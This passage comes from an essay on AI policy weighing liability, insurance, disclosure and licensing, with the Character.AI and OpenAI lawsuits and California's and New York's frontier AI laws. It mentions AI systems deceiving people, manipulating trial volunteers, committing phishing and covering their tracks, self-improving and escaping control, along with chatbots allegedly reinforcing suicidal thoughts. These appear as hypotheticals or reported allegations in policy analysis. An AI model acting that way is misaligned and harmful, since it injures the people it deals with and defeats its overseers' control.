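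The logic is sound, but in the worked example a negligence rule still does not get the developer with assets of 100 and an even chance of a lawsuit to take reasonable care. Suppose courts reliably treat spending 4.6 as reasonable care for a developer that could do 1,000 of harm. If the developer spends 1.6 instead, its expected payment to victims is 1, for a total of 2.6, so it prefers to be negligent. It would comply if it expected a disaster to cost it at least about 370 in court. Under strict liability, it would take the same care only if it expected to pay the full 1,000. Negligence therefore works over a wider range of expected payments, provided courts can work out the right level of care, but this requires much the same knowledge that regulators are supposed to lack.

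Whether a developer can escape suit depends partly on how it releases its models. The victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attackers used, and Ramakrishnan notes that proof is harder if the developer published the model's weights than if it kept the model on servers that log its use. A developer worried about lawsuits thus has a reason to publish the weights, which is the more dangerous kind of release. Where logs exist, they can make harm from AI easier to trace than a cancer with many possible causes, and the families now suing over chatbots' alleged part in suicides know which company to sue.

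Courts can make up for missing lawsuits by increasing damages. If victims sue only half the time, doubling the damages restores the full expected payment, as Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for Accidents*. A tax on risky activity is another remedy, though Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, would use it only to make up for missing lawsuits. But higher damages take nothing more from a developer that could not pay the original amount. In the worked example, a developer with assets of 100 loses 100 whether the judgment is 1,000 or 2,000.

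Administrative costs favour liability in one respect, because courts act only after harm occurs, while a regulator has to pay its inspectors every year. But Shavell cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar victims receive. For catastrophic risks, administrative costs should matter least of the four determinants, because there are few frontier developers to inspect and the possible losses are enormous. They matter much more for everyday harms, since no regulator could afford to check every answer a chatbot gives.

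### Later models

Several economists have changed Shavell's assumptions to see whether combining liability and regulation is still best. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, considered companies that are unsure how courts will judge negligence. This uncertainty distorts how much care they take, and a safety standard can correct the distortion. Like Shavell, they found that the standard should be lower than it would be without liability. In a comment on that paper, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) showed that the argument needs one additional, mild assumption.

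Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, raised a more serious objection. In the model of Kolstad and his co-authors, regulation alone could produce the right level of care, so liability was unnecessary. Schmitz argued that Shavell's case for combining the two depends on courts repeatedly setting damages too low. In the example with assets of 1,900 and an even chance of suit, courts that doubled the damages would reduce the average cost to 4.9 without any standard, the same result as the combination.

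Schmitz found a better reason to combine liability with a safety standard, which is that some injurers are richer than others. The standard controls those too poor for lawsuits to deter, while liability makes the rich ones take more care than the standard requires. This fits frontier AI quite well, since Google can pay for far more harm than a young company can. If the regulator could set a different standard for each level of wealth, then under Schmitz's model the poor companies would face the strict standard and the rich ones would be controlled by liability alone. California does the reverse and places its main duties on developers with high revenues. That may still be sensible, because Schmitz assumes that poor injurers are as dangerous as rich ones, whereas small AI companies seldom train the most capable models.

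Economists have also built models specifically for AI. In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua (2024) found that a well-designed liability rule can produce the right amount of research to reduce ordinary risks, but cannot fully do so for extreme risks, where the harm is too large for anyone to pay. In a later version, they add that regulation limiting the extreme risk can do better. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) examines a company that supplies a model to other businesses. Making the supplier liable gives it and its customers more reason to invest in safety, but also reduces the profits they could invest. In one case, the supplier raises its fees and safety does not change.

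*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) comes closest to addressing the dispute over limits. In its model, nobody knows how much harm an AI system will do, but the developer can learn more by first releasing it to a small group of users. If the developer and society hold the same beliefs about the risk, making the developer pay for all the harm leads it to test and release exactly as society would want. If the developer is more optimistic than society, it expects to pay less and releases systems that society would hold back. Liability also fails if the developer's payments cannot exceed its revenue.

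An upfront tax could correct for a developer's optimism only if the regulator knew how optimistic the developer was, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. The best policy in the model is therefore a form of licensing. The regulator allows either a full release or a test with a limited number of users. After a test, it approves the system or orders its withdrawal. If a release is irreversible, the regulator should forbid it unless the expected benefits exceed the expected harm.

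This is a strong result against relying on liability alone, but it depends on whose beliefs count. Guerreiro and his co-authors measure welfare by society's beliefs and assume that developers are never more pessimistic than society. If a developer is right and the regulator is too pessimistic, the same policy would keep a useful system off the market. In the 2023 version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, the same economists concluded that neither approval nor testing was enough, and that cheap mandatory testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome. Both versions support some check before release, but the 2023 version does not support dropping liability.

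### What the model leaves out

Shavell assumes that nobody may operate without meeting the standard, but a rule backed only by a modest fine is much weaker. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, point out that S.B. 53, California's frontier AI law, caps financial penalties at $1 million. A penalty of that size would hardly deter a developer that could save $3 billion by spending $1.6 billion on care instead of $4.6 billion.

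The parties in Shavell's model also do not compete with each other. In a race, a developer that spends on care also loses business, but a rival gains most of it, so society loses much less than the developer does. Suppose each dollar spent on care loses a developer another dollar of business. Even if the developer were certain to pay in full for 1,000 of harm, it would spend 3.9 on care instead of 4.6, which would double the chance of disaster. A standard that binds every competitor avoids this problem, but a national standard does not bind competitors abroad.

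Developers can also benefit from their competitors' safety research without paying for it. If one developer discovers how to make all AI models safer, its rivals face fewer lawsuits too, but liability rewards the discoverer only for the harm its own models no longer cause. Weil wants liability to be the centrepiece of AI governance, but concedes in an article for the Institute for Law & AI that it cannot solve this problem alone.

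Lawsuits also need surviving victims and a working court. If an AI system killed everyone, q would be zero and even the richest developer would pay nothing. The developer's executives would die too, which gives them a motive for caution that Shavell's formula omits, but a selfish executive would consider only their own death. A milder version of the problem arises whenever people die and courts can compensate for only part of the loss. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* shows that negligence liability alone is then inefficient, and that the best policy may combine it with regulation.

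Shavell's model also assumes that parties will go ahead, and covers only how carefully they act. Limits on AI often concern whether a developer should build or release a model at all. Suppose an AI model that could do 1,000 of harm would bring its developer 5 in benefits. With the best care, it costs 4.6 in precautions and 1 in expected harm, so nobody should build it. But under negligence law, a developer that takes reasonable care pays only the 4.6, so it would go ahead. A standard of care would also allow this. Strict liability would stop the developer only if it expected to pay more than about 550 in court for a disaster.

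Weil uses this weakness to argue for strict liability over negligence. Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find a company negligent for releasing a product at all, and cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A court that applied this to a frontier model would have to weigh the model's benefits against its dangers, as a licensing authority would, but after the release.

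## Lawsuits and insurance against AI developers

In practice, a claimant has to clear several hurdles before a developer pays anything, but Shavell's formula reduces these to whether the victim sues. Lawsuits encourage care only if developers expect some claimants to clear every hurdle. Megan Garcia got further than most with her 2024 suit against Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play invented characters.

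### From injury to changed conduct

Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. According to *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026), Garcia alleged that an emotionally manipulative chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts.

She had standing, the right to bring a case, because she and her son's estate had suffered a loss of their own. People who only face the risk of a future AI disaster usually lack standing, because US federal courts require an injury that has happened or is imminent. Lawsuits are therefore a poor way to prevent a dangerous release.

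She also had to show that Character.AI owed her son a duty. The company argued that the Constitution protected its chatbots' words as speech. In May 2025 the judge declined to accept that argument at such an early stage, let most of the claims proceed, and treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. That ruling helped later claimants, because product liability law lets them argue that a design is defective.

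To prove a breach, Garcia would have needed to show that the design was defective or that the company had failed to take a reasonable precaution, such as checking users' ages. She would then have had to prove causation, meaning that her son would probably have lived without the breach. This is often the hardest step. Courts have traditionally treated suicide, with some exceptions, as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation. A developer can make a similar argument when a criminal misuses its model.

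No jury decided these questions or the amount of damages. Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that in 2026 Character.AI settled several suits over teenagers' self-harm and suicide. The court dismissed Garcia's case in October. The settlements spared the families a trial but left other companies without a ruling on what a careful chatbot developer should do.

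Character.AI changed its product long before any judgment. Around the time Garcia sued, it added a pop-up that directed users who mentioned self-harm to a suicide prevention line. It introduced a separate model for teenagers in December 2024, and in November 2025 it stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. Lawsuits were not the only reason for these changes, because regulators and legislators were also pressing the company over children's safety. But liability can replace a rule only if it leads companies to make changes like these before a court rules against them.

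### Weil's case for strict liability

Character.AI could adopt precautions that everyone already understood, such as keeping children out, but Gabriel Weil's main objection to negligence law concerns dangers for which no adequate precaution exists. He observes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that when an SUV driver runs over a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, speeding or texting, but not whether the driver needed such a heavy vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk to others.

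Weil expects courts to treat AI in the same way. Suppose OpenAI runs all the standard tests before releasing a model, and a criminal then gets round its safeguards and runs an enormous scam. OpenAI would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Courts would check whether it used well-established safety techniques, but Weil doubts they would ask whether anyone should have built a system with that model's features when so little was known about making it safe (*The Case for AI Liability*, 2025). Ramakrishnan's drug case suggests that a court could ask this, though Weil may well be right that few would.

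Weil proposes strict liability. US law already applies it to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and remain very risky even when people take care. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite or keeps a tiger must pay for the resulting injuries, however careful they were. If courts treated frontier AI the same way, a developer could no longer avoid paying by following the industry's best practice, so it would have to consider whether a release was worth the harm it might do.

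A narrower version is Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and it sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and covers its tracks. The user had no reason to expect this, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution that would have prevented it. Under the bill, the victims could recover damages from the developer if the agent's conduct would be a civil wrong in a human and neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended it or could have foreseen it. Many civil wrongs depend on state of mind, so courts would presume that the agent had the state of mind they would infer from the same conduct in a human. The developer could rebut this presumption.

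Neither version helps when the harm exceeds what the developer can pay. Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses to address this. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial struggles to find volunteers, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The company can afford to compensate them. But the system deceived people in a way nobody intended, and a more capable system with the same fault might have waited for a chance to do something far worse. Weil would make the company pay for that larger risk as well as the actual injuries.

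The size of the payment depends on how many near misses happen for each catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage and there are 1,000 near misses per catastrophe. An average charge of $10 billion per near miss would then make developers pay for the whole expected harm. If there are only 10 near misses per catastrophe, the charge has to be $1 trillion, more than most developers or any insurer could pay. Weil accepts this limit and says that if near misses prove rare, society may need to fall back on an approval system like the one for new drugs.

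Constitutional law is a more immediate obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards will be lawful if they are much more than nine times the compensatory damages. A near miss that caused $10 million in injuries could therefore support punitive damages of about $90 million, not $10 billion.

Weil argues that one advantage of liability is that it works even when people disagree about how dangerous AI is, because nobody has to settle the matter before an injury occurs. This is true of compensation but not of punitive damages for near misses, which would require a court to estimate the chance and size of a catastrophe that never happened. Experts would disagree about those estimates in court, as they do in legislatures.

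### Less liability, or much more

Dean Ball, the policy writer who gave the example of a $5 trillion cyberattack, would instead limit lawsuits against developers. His paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that a government commission license private bodies to write safety and security standards. Developers could choose to join one of these bodies, which would audit them about once a year. In return, certified developers would get a safe harbour, meaning that nobody could sue them over harm done by customers who misused their models.

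Ball compares AI to the telephone. Victims of phone fraud can't sue the phone company, and he sees no more reason to hold an AI developer liable for what its customers do. He also expects competing private bodies to keep up with the technology better than a government agency would.

A developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent would lose the safe harbour's protection. The commission could also withdraw a certifying body's licence, which would remove protection from every company that body had certified. The safe harbour would not cover a model that escaped from internal testing and attacked outsiders, so OpenAI would still have had to answer for the Hugging Face breach. It would, however, cover the criminal's scam in Weil's example.

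The proposal's main weakness is its incentives. Developers would choose among the certifiers, so a certifier could win business by being lenient and would risk only its licence and future fees. A developer also has no reason to submit to audits in exchange for protection from lawsuits it doesn't fear. The proposal therefore needs a fairly strong threat of liability, at least for companies that stay out.

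The economist Robin Hanson wants extra liability for one kind of danger, an AI system that rapidly improves itself and escapes control. Hanson's *Foom Liability* (2023), named after a slang term for such a takeoff, offers a formula for the damages:

D = (M + H) × Fᴺ

Under one proposal, the owner of an AI system would be strictly liable for any harm it did. Damages would start at the harm plus a fixed minimum, and would then be multiplied by a set factor greater than one for each warning sign that contributed to the harm. The list of eight signs includes deception by the system, self-improvement and careless monitoring by its owner. With a minimum of $1 million and a factor of 3, a system that did $9 million of damage with four of the signs present would cost its owner $810 million ($10 million × 3⁴). Liability would therefore rise steeply as an accident came to resemble the start of a takeover.

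Hanson offered this partly as an alternative to a pause in AI development, but it might amount to a ban. A fine of this kind deters only companies that can pay it, so the law would probably have to require insurance, perhaps for tens of billions of dollars. If no insurer would sell such a policy, nobody could lawfully do the research. That would depend on how willing insurers were to take the risk and how broadly the law defined the systems that needed insurance. If the definition were too narrow, developers could design systems that fell outside it, and if companies could insure themselves, the requirement would barely constrain the richest ones.

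However, a developer could lift the restriction by persuading an insurer that its system was safe, whereas lifting an ordinary ban would require a change in the law. Hanson's scheme would leave the decision to people with money at stake, rather than to officials as licensing does.

At the start of October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. The main existing statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, targets people who break into computers intentionally, so it fits badly when an agent breaks in without anyone telling it to. The draft SAFE AI Act also has a clause on unintended actions. Criminal liability could deter companies in a way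 that damages cannot, because the fear of prosecution does not depend on how much money a company has.

### The suits against OpenAI

Most of the pending cases concern what chatbots tell people. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. More than a dozen private suits are also pending. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

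States avoid some of the hurdles that Garcia faced. An attorney general enforcing a consumer protection law generally does not have to show a personal injury, and can ask the court to impose penalties and order changes to a product. States also have less reason than a grieving family to settle quietly for money.

A deception claim depends on a mismatch between what a company says about its product and what it sells. OpenAI could remove that mismatch by making ChatGPT safer or, more cheaply, by promising less. These suits therefore discourage false reassurance better than they set a safety standard.

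An earlier private suit better shows how OpenAI responds. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI acknowledged the same day that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It announced parental controls within about a week, released them in September, and began work on estimating users' ages. Federal regulators also opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September, so the suit was not the only pressure on the company, but given the timing, it very likely had some effect.

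In the economic model, liability works best against a company that victims can identify and that can afford to pay damages. OpenAI fits that description, and it also had fairly cheap precautions available. No plaintiff in these suits asks a court to decide what OpenAI may train.

### The Character.AI bankruptcy

Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023, so it would have looked well able to pay any damages a court was likely to award. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*, and was looking for a buyer for what was left.

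Lawsuits alone did not cause Character.AI's collapse. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. But *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company considered its business unsustainable even without its legal problems. In 2025 it spent about $10 million a month on computing power, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays 404 Media's account of the court filings. By August 2026 it was losing $8–9 million a month.

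Character.AI had also lost some of its value long before the bankruptcy filing. *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups* (McKim, 2026) describes how Google hired the founders and licensed the technology instead of buying the company. The Wall Street Journal put the price of that 2024 deal at about $2.7 billion. Garcia had also sued Google, and the judge refused to drop it from the case, so she had a much richer defendant to pursue. Users with no claim against Google have to rely on what Character.AI has left.

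The auction took place at the start of December. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed only weeks earlier, won the platform with an offer of over $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Of this, $24.7 million is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney offered a further $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to some of the technology and certain legal claims. The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expected to complete them around the end of the month.

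Injured users will not receive all of that money. A bankruptcy filing halts private suits, and the claimants then seek payment from the company's estate. Lenders with security over particular assets are paid first from those assets. The costs of the bankruptcy come next, including legal fees and the expense of keeping the service running. Injured users without special priority share what remains with suppliers and other ordinary creditors.

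To illustrate, suppose the company has no secured lenders and bankruptcy uses up $20 million of its $45 million in cash. At its August rate, the company could easily lose that much between October and the end of December. If ordinary creditors were owed $50 million and injured users another $50 million, the remaining $25 million or so would pay everyone about 25 cents on the dollar, and a family awarded $4 million would receive about $1 million. The October filings that Bot Mutiny examined did not explain how the company would treat the lawsuits, and any liability insurance would improve the result.

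The claimants probably can't pursue the buyer either. Character.AI asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims as far as the law allows, according to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Bankruptcy courts permit such sales because buyers pay more for a business without its debts, which leaves more money for creditors. But the new owners can then keep running the chatbots, while the people the chatbots harmed get only a share of the proceeds.

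Attorneys general from 42 states have sought a remedy that doesn't depend on the company's wealth. In a filing on 20 November, they asked the judge to exclude sensitive data, and any models trained on them, from the sale. Jones notes that the Federal Trade Commission has imposed similar remedies before, as in 2022, when WW International had to destroy models built with data from children under 13. The attorneys general say the company's data include chats from about 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belong to minors. Character.AI says the buyer will not receive under-18s' accounts or associated data. However, deleting a conversation does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it.

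The states' request could stop a harmful model from being used again, which money cannot do. But it might also reduce the price, leaving less money for injured users.

The case shows that the judgment-proof problem depends on the assets a developer has when the claimant collects, a point Shavell's formula leaves open. Executives choosing safeguards in 2023 had a billion-dollar company to protect, at least on paper. A claimant who won in 2027 would collect from an estate worth a small fraction of that. A young AI company that expects either to become very large or to fail has less to fear from a lawsuit than its valuation suggests, because if it fails, its shareholders will lose everything anyway.

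### When insurers act as regulators

A law requiring developers to carry insurance would ensure that some money remained to pay claims after a bankruptcy. It might also make developers more careful, if insurers monitored them. But insurance can also make them less careful, because a company that has passed a risk to someone else has less reason to reduce it, which economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* sets out the conditions under which insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect.

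The developer in the worked example illustrates both effects. It could cause $1 trillion of harm, has $100 billion in assets, and faces an even chance of being successfully sued. Suppose an insurer could cover the full $1 trillion.

| | Spending on care | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $1.6 billion | 2% |
| Full cover, premium unrelated to care | $0 | 10% |
| Full cover, premium set by the developer's care | $3.9 billion | 0.2% |

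If the premium doesn't depend on the developer's conduct, the developer gains nothing from being careful and spends nothing on care. When the premium is based on the expected payout, each dollar spent on care lowers the premium, and the developer spends close to the best amount, $4.6 billion. No real insurer could cover $1 trillion, so the improvement would be smaller in practice.

The example also shows why developers would not buy such a policy voluntarily. Care and the premium would together cost $4.9 billion, while an uninsured developer would pay only $2.6 billion for care and expected damages, because bankruptcy would free it from paying the rest of the damages.

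Besides setting prices, an insurer can influence its customers by inspecting them, refusing cover to those who ignore safety standards, making them pay part of any loss, and rejecting claims that result from gross negligence. Some insurers have also funded safety research and lobbied for stricter regulation. But others have cut prices to win business, accepted box-ticking in place of real precautions, or encouraged clients to hide information that might help someone sue them.

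*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that insurers can contribute most on catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the customer, because companies tend to underestimate such events and market pressure does little to discourage carelessness about them. Insurers can add less on small or product-related harms, where customers and ordinary lawsuits already exert some pressure. But catastrophes are also the risks that insurers usually exclude and have the least data to price.

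The paper proposes a narrow mandate requiring frontier developers to insure against catastrophic risks, preferably through a mutual, a single specialised insurer that they would own jointly. A single insurer would have no rivals to undercut, and the members would have a reason to watch one another because they would share the losses. The mandate would forbid developers to use a pure captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers, because the risk would stay with that company. The author, Cristian Trout, works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though the company did not fund the research.

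If developers could not operate without the mutual's cover, being refused cover would have much the same effect as being refused a licence. Developers would also own the mutual, which might make its decisions well informed, but they could all profit from lenient standards when victims' losses exceeded what the mutual would ever have to pay.

### Evidence from other industries

Texas tried a modest form of compulsory insurance for its oil and gas producers, many of which were small companies that could go bankrupt and leave the state to deal with leaking wells. From the early 2000s, it required every operator to post a bond, a financial guarantee the operator would lose if it failed to clean up. Blanket bonds ranged from $25,000 for a small operator to $250,000 for one with 100 wells or more.

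Producers came under the rule at different times, as their annual licences came up for renewal. Judson Boomhower used this in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) to compare producers that already had to comply with those that did not yet. About 6 per cent of producers left the market immediately. They were mostly small and were more likely to have poor environmental records. Among the producers that stayed, the smallest 80 per cent cut oil production by about 4 per cent on average. Environmental outcomes, including those related to groundwater pollution, improved sharply.

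This is strong evidence that the judgment-proof problem is real and that a financial requirement can reduce it. It also supports part of the objection to Hanson, because the bond kept some companies from operating at all, though most of them seem to have been companies that should not have been operating. The main difficulty in applying it to AI is scale. Sureties had long experience of oil wells and were guaranteeing thousands of dollars, whereas a frontier developer would need cover for billions against accidents that have never happened.

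*The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), by Pat Akey and Ian Appel, examines what happens when liability becomes weaker. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court made it harder to hold a parent company liable for cleaning up its subsidiary's pollution. Some regional appeals courts had previously applied a broader rule, so the decision gave parents new protection in those regions and changed little elsewhere. The paper compares plants in the two groups of regions before and after the ruling, and finds that subsidiaries whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic emissions by 5 to 9 per cent. These plants invested less in equipment to reduce pollution and did not appear to be producing more.

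The result is good evidence that companies respond to liability, since the same kinds of plant behaved differently once their parent companies had less to lose. But the response was fairly small. An AI developer would also have a reason to place its riskiest work in a thinly funded subsidiary if liability law did not reach the parent company.

Even a company that can pay for the harm it causes may find it profitable to cause it. For decades DuPont used a toxic chemical called PFOA, or C8, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia, and the chemical got into local drinking water. The pollution eventually cost DuPont around $1 billion. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales, 2017), which draws on internal company documents disclosed in court, concludes that polluting was still the profitable choice when DuPont made it, given a reasonable estimate of the chance of being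 caught, and was not the result of ignorance, bad luck or poor management. The paper also finds that preventing the harm would have cost less than the damage to people's health.

Delay accounts for much of this. DuPont managers discussed the contamination in 1984, but the company and its spin-off Chemours did not settle about 3,500 injury claims until 2017. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a $1 billion bill due in 33 years has a present value of about $43 million. If the managers had thought there was a one-in-five chance of ever having to pay it, avoiding it would have been worth less than $9 million to them.

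Shapira and Zingales attribute the failure of lawsuits, regulation and reputation to DuPont's control over most of the information about what it was doing. DuPont lost that control after a farmer whose cattle were dying sued, and his lawyer obtained the company's files.

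## Disclosure, incident reports and whistleblowers

The people drinking DuPont's chemical learned the facts only because of a lawsuit. Disclosure laws are meant to get such information out sooner by making companies publish what they know about their own risks. Disclosure doesn't prohibit anything, so it makes people safer only if the developer publishes something, somebody reads and understands it, that person does something the developer cares about, and the developer responds by becoming safer.

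Disclosure can fail to improve safety at any of four steps. The developer may leave out the important facts or never have looked for them. Its reports on new models often run to more than 100 pages, and few outsiders can judge whether the tests in them were any good. A reader who does understand them may still have no way to act, unless they are a regulator who can impose a fine or a customer who can leave. Finally, the developer may improve its figures without improving safety. If each step worked 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all four would succeed together only 24 per cent of the time.

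### Restaurants, surgeons and mines

For years the standard example of successful disclosure was Los Angeles County's restaurant hygiene grades. In 1998 the county began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade from their latest inspection in their windows. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared the county with the rest of California and found that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 per cent.

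The law professor Daniel Ho has since undermined much of this. His *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), which covers more than 700,000 inspections in ten places, found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A, so the grades gave customers almost no information. In New York, a restaurant's result on one inspection did little to predict its next. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), by Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader, re-examined the Los Angeles figures. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before grading began, so illness was bound to fall afterwards, and it fell just as much in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. Los Angeles restaurants may still have become cleaner, but there is no longer good evidence that the cards kept people out of hospital.

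Disclosure can change behaviour without improving results, as happened with surgeons' report cards. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass operations, adjusted for how ill the patients were. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in those states with similar patients elsewhere. Doctors knew more about their patients than the adjustment captured, so they could protect their ratings by avoiding the riskiest ones. Surgery shifted towards healthier patients, costs rose, and sicker patients did worse.

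A study of mines is more encouraging. A 2010 US finance law required mine owners that report to the stock market regulator to include their safety records in their financial reports, although a government website already published those records. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners did not have to file such reports. Safety citations fell by 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent, while output per worker fell by about 0.9 per cent. Because the records were already public, the improvement probably came from investors and executives seeing figures they had not been looking at.

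Like the surgeons, AI developers could improve their reported results by choosing easier tests or leaving their riskiest models out of the reports. They would find it harder to copy the mines' reporting, which relies on injuries being frequent enough to count every quarter. None of these studies tests disclosure as a substitute for limits, because in each case it supplemented other rules. Restaurants had to obey health codes, surgeons needed licences, and federal inspectors could close a dangerous mine.

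### How California dropped its limit

California nearly enacted a limit on frontier AI, then chose disclosure instead. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), passed that August, would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing to train. It would have barred developers from releasing such a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Before training began, developers would also have needed security measures, a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down.

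Under the bill, developers would have decided for themselves whether a risk was reasonable, without needing a license. The attorney general could then have asked a court to overrule them, and the court would have had the final say on what was reasonable. A developer that faithfully followed its own protocol could still have lost, because the bill made the quality of the protocol relevant but not conclusive.

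Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them for something risky, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He also commissioned a report on what to do instead, which became the basis of S.B. 53. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that a rule made too early may entrench a bad policy, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. They defend S.B. 53 as a way to produce the evidence for better rules later. They still call it a first step and want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

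Under S.B. 53, which took effect in January 2026, a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The law's text, archived online as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the framework to describe how the developer sets danger thresholds, reduces risks and decides whether to release a model. It does not set the thresholds or forbid the release of a model that crosses one. A developer may loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

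This is still a real change from the voluntary promises of 2023, because a large developer that breaks its own framework, or makes a materially misleading statement about following it, now breaks the law. But the easiest way to avoid a violation is to promise less. *The Conscience Fallacy* makes a related objection, that such laws enforce boundaries the developer drew and let it decide which risks other people should tolerate, a decision S.B. 1047 would have left to a court.

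Published frameworks may do more good indirectly, through negligence suits. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat that lacked a working radio receiver. Most tugs lacked one too, but the court found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo it could save. Similarly, one developer's framework could show that a precaution was known and affordable, which would make it harder for a rival to excuse its absence. But the paper also warns against relying on formal compliance, which before the Fukushima disaster hid serious problems in Japan's nuclear industry that people preferred to overlook.

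Under S.B. 53, the public also learns little about models that a developer keeps to itself. The developer must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model to outsiders. For internal deployment, it sends confidential summaries, usually every three months, to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of the state's Office of Emergency Services. This matters more now that, by the employees' accounts in November, the strongest models are unreleased.

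### New York's retreat

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a limit much like S.B. 1047's. The version in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) prohibited large developers from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That version already lacked whistleblower protections and mandatory outside audits, which MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists among the provisions dropped from earlier drafts.

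Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes to it, and signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaces the original text with one close to California's law and removes the ban on unreasonably risky releases.

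| | S.B. 1047 (vetoed) | S.B. 53 | RAISE as first passed | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Release at unreasonable risk** | Forbidden | Not forbidden | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
| **Deadline for incident reports** | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Near misses** | Reportable if they show increased risk | Mostly not reportable | Reportable if they show increased risk | Mostly not reportable |
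| **Court order to stop a violation** | Available | Not provided for | Available | Not provided for |

S.B. 53 and the amended RAISE Act both shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

New York kept some provisions that California lacks. From 1 January 2027, when the act takes effect, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer it at the developers' expense. The office can add reporting requirements without going back to the legislature. No large frontier developer may develop or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement of who owns it and whom to contact. This requirement is formally a limit, but the developer does not need the office's approval for the model, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

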